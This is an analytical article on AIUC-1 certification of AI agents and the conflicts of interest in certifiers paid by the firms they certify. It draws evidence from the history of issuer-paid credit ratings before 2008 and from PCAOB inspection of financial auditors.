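Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for the attack tests, but AIUC says it runs the technical evaluations itself while the auditors assess controls.

Lenny Zeltser is a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, but he worries about how much it can prove.

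AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, which lets each vendor choose which product to submit and which tools and data the assessment will cover. Recraft (2025), which makes an AI image generator, illustrates how broadly the term can apply. In December 2025 it announced that it was the first company of its kind to earn the certificate. In its FSB submission, AIUC proposes defining an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Whether an image generator fits that definition depends on what else the product can do. The certificate may still be worth having, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it concerns an agent that can do things like issue refunds.

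Zeltser also objects that clients pick their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he says that promises of "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Clients have a choice of firms for AIUC-1. BSI, the British standards organisation, offers the audit of operational controls, and the accounting firm Sensiba advertises AIUC-1 work. When Schellman announced its partnership with AIUC, Dattani praised it for making certification "faster and more efficient". A fast audit may still be rigorous, but clients can notice speed more easily than rigour.

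However, a lenient auditor can do only limited damage, because AIUC runs the attack tests whichever auditor the client chooses. A company can still look for an auditor who is lenient about documents, but it can't take its agent to several testers and show customers only the pass. AIUC will also know how often the agent has failed, and could solve much of the problem of hidden attempts by publishing that history with each certificate.

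Zeltser also points out that only AIUC accredits its auditors. Its description of AIUC-1 as a standard therefore rests on its own authority. By contrast, outside bodies can accredit companies that certify against ISO 42001, as three have done for BSI, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, governs SOC 2.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He credits the security researcher Zack Korman with the argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that sells certificates for its own standard has a reason to write requirements that customers can meet, and a tester that earns money when clients later buy insurance has a reason to pass them. In Mindgard's account, Korman's argument holds regardless of how AIUC has set up the insurance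 side.

Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is fair about who the customer is but weaker about competition, since a bond issuer could go to another agency, while a company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate can get it only from AIUC. The company can still do without one, and Mindgard expects rival standards for agents to appear. AIUC is a young firm, and its business model depends on universal adoption of the standard, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with its chief executive. Failing many early customers could hurt the business, but so could a scandal, and Zeltser doesn't identify any agent that AIUC wrongly certified.

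### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani argued that insurers don't want a standard so onerous that nobody buys a policy, but they don't want a lax one either, because they pay when something goes wrong. The podcast's host disclosed that he had invested in AIUC.

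He and Kvist cite two historical precedents for this. In both, the people who set safety standards answered to the insurers who paid for fire damage. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, had to pay when a house burned down, so it set rules for how houses were built and sent inspectors to check. Around 1900, when electricity was causing house fires, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to set safety standards for electrical products and test against them.

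AIUC works with established insurers and, in the words of TBPN Digest, borrows their "balance sheet capacity". According to Mindgard, which cites media reports, AIUC is not itself a licensed insurance carrier, so a licensed partner issues the policies and must pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of AIUC's partners. AIUC designs and prices the insurance, commits the carrier to cover and keeps a commission on the premiums. It may also earn a contingent commission, a bonus that depends on how the carrier's policies perform.

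Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this affects AIUC's incentives. Suppose 100 companies each pay a $100,000 premium. AIUC keeps 15 per cent, or $1.5 million, and gets another 5 per cent, or $500,000, if total claims stay below an agreed level. Then one certified agent leaks customer records, and the resulting $5 million claim pushes the total over that level. The carrier pays the claim. AIUC loses the $500,000 bonus but keeps the $1.5 million.

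The founders' reply has some merit, because losing half a million dollars would matter to a start-up. The carrier might also refuse to renew the arrangement, which would cost AIUC far more. But however large the claim, AIUC's immediate loss is limited to the bonus, and without a contingent commission it would have no immediate loss. The reply therefore describes the carrier's incentives much better than AIUC's.

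A carrier with millions at stake could keep AIUC honest by demanding test records or checking some agents itself, but it isn't yet in a good position to do so. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers don't know how to price AI risk, and Dattani explained that their pricing models can use AIUC's red-team results as synthetic data in place of a history of losses. The carrier therefore starts out judging AIUC's customers largely by AIUC's own tests. Claims will eventually provide an independent check, but an agent's model may have changed several times before there are enough claims to learn from.

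Even a well-informed insurer can profit from covering an unsafe agent if it charges a premium that matches the risk, so it doesn't need every certified agent to be safe. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the price and availability of AIUC's cover depend on the audit results, with better terms for safer systems. Customers could therefore learn more from the premium, which they usually don't see, than from the certificate, which is the same for an agent that barely qualified and one that qualified easily.

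Insurance is also a separate purchase that companies may make after certification. If a certified company doesn't buy it, no insurer loses money when the agent fails, and the founders' reply doesn't apply. A relying party persuaded by that reply should ask whether the agent is insured, who the insurer is, and whether the policy covers the harm they are worried about.

### What AIUC asks banks to record, and what its customers announce

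The FSB had asked for comments on how banks and other financial institutions should adopt AI. In its answer, AIUC disclosed that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and then gave a good account of what a certificate leaves out. For any important or high-risk use of AI, it wants the institution to write down an assurance conclusion that identifies:

- the system assessed and its "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and limits within which it may work
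- the evidence and tests considered
- important findings and limitations
- the remaining risks and any conditions on approval
- the person accountable for the decision
- the events or changes that will require a reassessment.

AIUC illustrates this with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, much like the retailer's agent in the earlier example. The file would show how the company restricts the agent's payment tools, what limits it sets on transactions, and what happened when an independent tester tried to get past them. It would also record the pass criterion, the findings, the repairs and the retest. With that file, the insurer could tell which kind of repair the retailer had made.

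AIUC also lists changes that should lead an institution to reassess a system, including a new model or model version, different safety settings, rewritten instructions, new data sources or tools, wider permissions, more autonomy, a new group of customers, a serious incident and a newly discovered capability. The institution should work out which tests each change affects and repeat those rather than start again. AIUC's list is much clearer than the conditions in HITRUST's sample letter.

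AIUC-1's requirements are looser than this advice. A certified company must document which changes to its system need formal review and test those changes internally before deploying them, but the company itself decides which changes go on the list. If the retailer moved its agent to a new model the day after a quarterly test, the requirements would not by themselves require an outside test for another three months.

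AIUC is describing a record for a bank to keep about its own use of AI, so a vendor's press release can't be expected to include all of it. But the bank would need much of the information from the vendor, and most customers first hear of a certificate from these announcements.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. It said that its technology powers more than three million voice agents, in customer support, sales, scheduling and other work, and that these can now be insured "just like any other employee". Those agents do different jobs, presumably with different tools and permissions. According to AIUC's own advice to the FSB, a provider's certificate doesn't show that any particular agent is properly configured, so a bank using one to discuss customers' accounts would need its own assessment.

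Recraft opens its announcement by claiming to be first in its field and describes AIUC-1 as an independent standard for testing how AI behaves in production. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an entry in a public register, is less promotional. It identifies the product as a platform for coaching sales staff and checking their work, and explains that AIUC-1 certification applies to a specific AI system or product and involves quarterly red-teaming. This helps a buyer establish what kind of product AIUC certified, but according to AIUC's own list, the buyer would also need to know the version, the permissions, the failures testers found and the remaining risks.

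The standard gives companies little reason to publish these. Its requirement to keep model cards and similar documentation about major systems is optional. Another requires companies to control the release of technical details that could help an attacker, and the accompanying guidance suggests limiting public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics. There is a security argument for this, since a list of an agent's tools and past failures would help anyone planning to attack it. But a vendor can share unpublished details with a customer under a confidentiality agreement, and AIUC suggests giving different recipients different levels of detail.

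Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the one they use. He also advises them to request the evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since in his reading the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

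## Credit ratings: what happened when the rated company paid

Economists can test Zeltser's comparison with credit ratings unusually well because the rating agencies changed who paid them, and ratings can be checked against whether the bonds later defaulted.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch express it in letters, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade. Regulations forbid some institutions from holding lower-rated bonds and require banks and insurers to keep more capital against riskier bonds. A better rating therefore lowers the interest a company pays.

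The agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. That business depended on subscribers not passing the ratings on. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes an earlier observation that the agencies moved to charging issuers just as cheap photocopying spread. Since then, most investors have read ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee for a $500 million bond would be $212,500.

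### What S&P's ratings did after 1974

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or safer bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings, so neither explains why S&P caught up.

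The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The rise appeared only in bonds where S&P could expect a larger fee or where the issuer had weaker credit, and so more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is the best evidence that the fee caused the rise. But this was one switch by one agency, and anything else that changed at S&P in mid-1974 could also have affected its ratings.

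S&P may also have raised its ratings because it had learned good news. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies take a company's confidential information into account only when the company pays. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation. After the switch, the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies were associated with higher future profits, and those agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default than investor-paid agencies.

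The two findings are compatible, because agencies may have favoured the companies that paid them and also learned more about those companies. A red-team tester is in a similar position, since a paying client can give the tester source code and logs that an outsider would never see.

### When inflating a rating pays

An agency that inflates a rating gains a fee now and risks its reputation later. Suppose the extra fee is f, the chance that investors find out is p, and the future business the agency would then lose is worth V. It makes money by inflating when

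f > p × V

If a rating agency earns a fee of 1 by inflating a rating but would lose future business worth 20 if caught, inflating is profitable only when the chance of detection is below 5 per cent. At 4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the fee. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2, so the agency does better by being honest.

Inaccurate ratings take a long time to detect. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, and a single default proves little, because even among bonds that deserve an A, a few are expected to default. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that the agency's track record was "our bread and butter", but investors can judge that record only after many defaults.

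Competition can make honesty less valuable to a rating agency. If a new rival will take much of the agency's future business, V might fall from 20 to 8. A 10 per cent chance of detection then means an expected loss of only 0.8, and an agency that used to be honest has a reason to inflate its ratings. Economists disagree about this, because competition also lets customers punish a bad agency by moving to another. Agencies also have more reason to inflate during a boom that everyone expects to end, because today's fees are large compared with future ones.

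The formula treats the agency as a single decision-maker. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) points out that staff may gain from being known as accommodating even when the firm would lose. Fees from one important client can also outweigh the firm's wider stake in its reputation.

### Honest agencies and inflated ratings

Published ratings can be too high even if no agency inflates them. In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), issuers collect several honest ratings and publish the best. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high, correctly, or one step too low. A single rating is then right on average. An issuer that asks three agencies has a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one rating that is too high, and the best of the three is on average two-thirds of a step too high.

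If the product is harder to judge and the errors are three steps instead of one, the same shopping raises the published rating by two steps on average. This is why Skreta and Veldkamp predict more shopping, and more bias, as products become more complex.

Investors who know that agencies inflate ratings can allow for it. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's 2012 model therefore includes trusting investors, who take published ratings at face value. In their model, an agency gains more from inflating ratings when more investors are trusting, and competition makes the problem worse because an issuer unhappy with its rating can go to another agency.

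A certifier without rivals has a different reason to tell buyers little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a monopoly certifier may reveal only that a product meets a minimum standard. Suppose 100 sellers have products worth anything from nothing to $100, spread evenly, and buyers can't tell them apart. The certifier could certify all of them for just under $50 each. Buyers would pay $50, the average value, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one was worthless, so every seller would pay the fee and the certifier would collect nearly $5,000. If it published each product's exact value instead, its best flat fee would be $50, which only the sellers of the better half would pay, for a total of about $2,500.

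The certifier in Lizzeri's model never lies. If some products were harmful, it would exclude those but not distinguish among the rest. AIUC-1, which only AIUC can issue, has a single grade, as Lizzeri's result would suggest, though a single grade is also easier to explain to customers.

Rating agencies publish many grades. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips show in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* that a monopoly agency may group sellers into several broad classes and leave some unrated. They studied S&P's entry into the market for insurance company ratings, which A.M. Best had dominated. Becker and Milbourn note that the content of the ratings improved.

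### Securitised debt before 2008

The most expensive rating failures were in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank sets up a company that buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities and pays for it by selling notes in layers, called tranches. Losses in the pool hit the lowest tranche first, so a larger AAA tranche at the top leaves less beneath it to absorb them. If the top 70 per cent of the notes are AAA, the pool can lose up to 30 per cent of its value before the AAA holders lose anything.

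Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one agency's internal data on 916 CDOs. A later paper by the two and a colleague identifies the agency as S&P. In their 2009 draft, which covers deals from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang compared the agency's computer model with a simple simulation of their own. The two agreed fairly well on how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the agency's model and the ratings the agency actually gave was only 0.49.

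The rest came from adjustments the agency made after running its model. These made the AAA tranche larger in 84 per cent of cases and averaged 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals that looked worst, the model supported an AAA tranche of 42.6 per cent, but the agency allowed 69.4 per cent. In the best fifth, the agency added almost nothing. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance didn't explain the adjustments. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

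The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Until April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, one category lower. Allowing for both departures, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. They value the difference at about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

This does not prove that the agency made the adjustments to please its clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and, according to S&P's president, found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. The emails did include an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

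Stronger evidence comes from comparing the agencies. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether banks had merely shopped among honest agencies or whether the agencies had relaxed their standards to keep the business, which they call catering. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA, though they should have been safer if the agencies were honest. Investors evidently expected them to be safer, because they accepted lower yields on them.

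The researchers had the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default together differed by 57.2 per cent on average, yet the agencies usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. Where Moody's model supported 10 per cent more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upward by 7 per cent. Moody's made a smaller adjustment of 3.5 per cent when S&P's assumptions were more generous. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that they did not reflect good information missing from the models.

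Two former managers at Moody's described the pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. Gary Witt said banks threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way. Eric Kolchinsky said he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker then got his two AAA ratings with another agency's help.

Shopping may still have played some part. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as the shopping theory predicts, but their data end before many of the downgrades. Shopping and catering call for different remedies. If issuers had to disclose every rating they requested, investors could correct for shopping, just as the insurer could if it knew about an agent's four failed attempts. Disclosure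 does little about catering, because an agency that has already relaxed its standard produces no bad rating to disclose.

### Fitch and Egan-Jones

Both defenders and critics of the agencies have looked to competition as a remedy. Two rivals entered the corporate bond ratings market on different terms, and the results suggest that it matters who pays a rival.

Fitch, like Moody's and S&P, charged issuers. In a typical industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used those differences to study how competition affected the two older agencies between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings of companies were higher by the equivalent of one step for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself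 over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the effect was smaller, equivalent to one step for about one company in nine. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which care more about their ratings.

The ratings also became worse at separating good borrowers from bad. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn checked whether default had become harder to predict in those industries, but accounting figures predicted it as well as before. They think competition reduced the value of a good reputation, which is the fall in V described above.

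Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined Fitch's growth in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no link with inflated ratings. They and Becker and Milbourn disagree over whether Fitch happened to expand in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule that out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone, but Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random, so that share may itself be related to how ratings later changed.

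Egan-Jones is a credit rating agency paid by investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones started covering them, using about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's chance of default with a standard financial model, Merton/KMV. After Egan-Jones started coverage, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to that estimate, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the paper. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that investors found them more informative.

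S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had been copying Egan-Jones for information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. The pattern makes more sense if a published lower rating exposes an inflated one, raising the chance of detection, p. Unlike Egan-Jones, Fitch competed for S&P's fees and put pressure on them.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, and that coverage by S&P had no such effect.

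A customer could apply this on a small scale to AI agents by paying for a few new attacks of its own. Even an occasional outside result would give a certifier reason to worry about false passes.

### Evidence that reputation worked

Issuer-paid ratings were still useful, and some research finds little sign of bias towards clients. Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined Moody's and S&P ratings from 1997 to 2002. They reasoned that if the agencies delayed bad news for valuable clients, bond prices would fall further before those clients' downgrades. They found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Their study period ended while Fitch was still gaining market share, so the result is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's.

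*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to game the process. Bond buyers seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

Default rates show that the agencies put debt in roughly the right order, but also that ratings got some things wrong. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a defence of the issuer-pays system by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that lower-rated debt defaulted more often over ten years. This was true of ordinary corporate bonds, and even of mortgage securities and CDOs during the crisis.

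The same grade nevertheless meant very different default rates for different kinds of debt. Among A-rated bonds between 1980 and 2010, no municipal or sovereign bond defaulted, but 26.97 per cent of structured-finance tranches did, according to a summary of research by the Review of Finance. Ratings could still have helped an investor choose between two CDO tranches, but they would have badly misled one whose rule was to buy anything rated A.

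This is awkward for red-team certificates with a single grade. If the certifier's standard becomes less strict, a customer can't insist on a higher grade, as a bond investor can by choosing AAA over BBB.

### Why CDOs fared worse than company bonds

A company that disliked its likely rating from Moody's or S&P couldn't avoid it. Both agencies rated essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, which they could do because companies publish their accounts. But the bank behind a CDO could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information about the deal. If it had already hired the agency, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the result private.

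A bank could also redesign the product by changing the size of a CDO's tranches or the assets in its pool, whereas a manufacturer can't quickly rearrange its factories and debts to get from BBB to A. The bank had free access to the agencies' software, so it could try different designs until one just qualified. CDOs designed this way might all sit at the very bottom of their grade. An error in the model that made little difference to an ordinary bond could then mean that a whole class of these products had been rated too highly.

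Such errors were likely because a CDO's rating depended heavily on how often its assets would default together, and Moody's and S&P's estimates of this differed widely. Investors had little history to check either estimate against.

The volume of business made matters worse. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The downgrades came close together. Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 in November 2007 alone, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten steps.

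An AI agent resembles a CDO more than a company bond in most of these respects. Its developer controls access to it, can change it between tests and may know roughly how the tester works. The market also has no long record of failures. But unlike a bank resizing tranches, the developer may be making real repairs.

### Attempts at reform

After the crisis, lawmakers in the United States and Europe mostly let issuers keep paying for ratings and tried to supervise the agencies better. According to Langenbucher, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 expanded the SEC's oversight, added rules on conflicts of interest and internal controls, and required agencies to publish statistics on how their ratings had performed. The act also made suing an agency for fraud easier in principle, but this had limited effect in practice. The European Union required agencies to register and disclose their methods. In 2013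 it added some mandatory rotation of agencies and made them liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

A more radical proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their rating agency. In May 2010 the US Senate approved a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to rate each new structured product. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead ordered the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but did not create the board. Assignment was therefore never tested with rating agencies, although researchers in India later reported a test with environmental auditors.

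Critics of assignment say that it would remove a reason to inflate ratings without making anyone better at rating. Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* supports this by citing the period from July 2007 to June 2009, when, it argues, S&P no longer had any commercial reason to inflate its ratings of subprime securities. The objection is partly right, because assignment couldn't have supplied the missing data on how mortgages default together. But it could have removed the banker's threat to take the next deal to another agency, and S&P's adjustments towards Moody's results had little to do with missing data.

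Returning to investor payment would also have problems. In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but can't take over the market, partly because other investors benefit without paying. The same problem had become hard to ignore in the 1970s, when photocopiers made it easy to share ratings.

Investors can also want inflated ratings. A fund allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, or an insurer that needs less capital to hold them, benefits when a high-yielding bond is rated investment grade. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) presents evidence that such rules can inflate investor-paid ratings too. An earlier paper, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), found that investors' preferences can bias ratings, but that scrutiny from a company's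 other investors can counteract the bias. A customer that needs a supplier's AI certificate to satisfy its own insurer may likewise not want the supplier to fail.

China is nevertheless trying to have investors pay for ratings. After several top-rated companies defaulted, its rating agencies began a pilot in which investors would probably pay for full reports while summaries stayed free, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025).

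Recent research gives less reason to expect that changing who pays will be enough. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often.

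This doesn't overturn the evidence from 1974. Jiang and colleagues followed one agency through a change in who paid it, whereas Qin and Zhou compared agencies that also differ in staff and methods. If Xia is right, competition from Egan-Jones had also improved S&P's ratings by the time of the comparison. But issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, and one did better than Egan-Jones while the other did worse. Bond investors can discover such differences by checking decades of ratings against defaults, but buyers of AI certificates have no comparable record for any tester.

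## Financial audit: client-paid auditors under public inspection

Companies pay for their own financial audits, much as bond issuers pay for ratings, but in the United States a public regulator inspects the auditors. Congress set up this system in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. It let companies keep paying their auditors but added rules about who hires the auditor, what else the auditor may sell to the same client, and who re-examines the auditor's work. There are now two decades of evidence on how well those checks work.

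### What an audit opinion claims

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, "in all material respects", under published accounting rules. An error is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which is $5 million for a company earning $100 million. If that company's sales director has invented $20 million of profitable sales, the accounts are materially wrong. The accounts may still be fair if a clerk has stolen $50,000, and an auditor who missed the theft may have done nothing wrong. A small error can also be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

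The auditor claims to have "reasonable assurance", which auditing standards describe as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. They don't give a number. Textbooks explain the idea with a formula:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent risk that the accounts are materially wrong and its tests miss the error. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the accounts contain such an error, its tests must miss no more than one in ten such errors. If it puts that chance at 20 per cent, its tests can miss one in four. An auditor that wants to please a client can therefore do less work by starting with a lower estimate of that chance, and investors will see the same opinion.

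Auditors must look for fraud that would make the accounts materially wrong, but managers who forge documents together can defeat even a careful audit. Auditors must also warn investors if they have substantial doubt that the company will survive roughly the next year. Companies dread this warning, called a going-concern opinion, because it can frighten off lenders. Its absence doesn't guarantee survival. A company in terrible financial shape can get a clean opinion if its accounts report its condition accurately.

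### Enron and the 2002 reforms

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by more than half a billion dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work, and would have lost both sources of income if it lost the client. Langenbucher notes that concern for reputation is an especially weak safeguard when a gatekeeper also earns consulting fees from the client.

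Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, opposed some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit regulator, says that Andersen's partners had gained stronger personal financial incentives and its local offices more independence, so the firm didn't reliably act on the right answer even when someone there knew it. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, the firm had collapsed.

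The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made four changes that matter here:

- Audit firms may no longer sell their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. They can still do tax work if the client's audit committee approves.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years, although the firm itself can stay.
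- The audit committee, made up of directors who are independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and can punish them.

Auditors can't do bookkeeping or design systems for the clients they audit, which stops them from checking their own work. No such ban applies to AIUC, which helps a client close gaps and then attacks the client's agent. An audit committee of directors who represent the shareholders chooses the auditor, instead of the managers who wrote the accounts. That would help less with AI certificates, because many of the people relying on them are customers and insurers, whom the directors don't represent.

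The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, which the SEC set at $306 million for 2026, according to CFO Dive. A company still pays its auditor, but it can't choose the inspectors who check the auditor's work or withhold the fee if they are strict.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review the files, concentrating on the parts most likely to be wrong, often revenue. If they conclude that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, they record a Part I.A deficiency. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of the report before the PCAOB publishes the final version.

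*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC.

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
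| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports a further improvement.

A deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor who never checked whether the stock in a warehouse existed has done a deficient audit even if all of it was there. In its 2026 report on Deloitte, the PCAOB warns readers not to assume that a deficiency implies a material misstatement.

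The percentages also don't estimate the share of a firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk and only some at random. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 200 difficult and 800 simple, and that 20 per cent of the difficult ones and 2 per cent of the simple ones are deficient. Its true deficiency rate is 5.6 per cent. If inspectors review 48 difficult audits and 16 simple ones, they will report about 15.5 per cent on average. If they review 32 of each the next year, they will report about 11 per cent, although the firm hasn't improved. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable between firms or between years.

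According to the PCAOB's 2026 report on KPMG, the law bars it from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, it published withheld parts of two older reports because the criticisms in them had not been addressed in that time. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but a company choosing an auditor in the meantime may not know that anything is wrong.

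### Whether inspection changes what auditors do

The PCAOB has to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, so researchers have no ready-made comparison group of uninspected American auditors. But some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

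The result is persuasive because clients dislike these warnings, and auditors who only wanted to keep their fees would issue fewer of them. Lamoreaux found the effect both in countries with their own audit regulator and in those without one, so the PCAOB seems to have added something to local supervision. But countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out may differ in other ways, and an auditor afraid of inspectors may warn too often.

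Investors' behaviour also provides evidence. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the fact that companies came under the inspection system at different times, depending on their auditors and financial year-ends. Share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more but doesn't show that the extra trust was justified.

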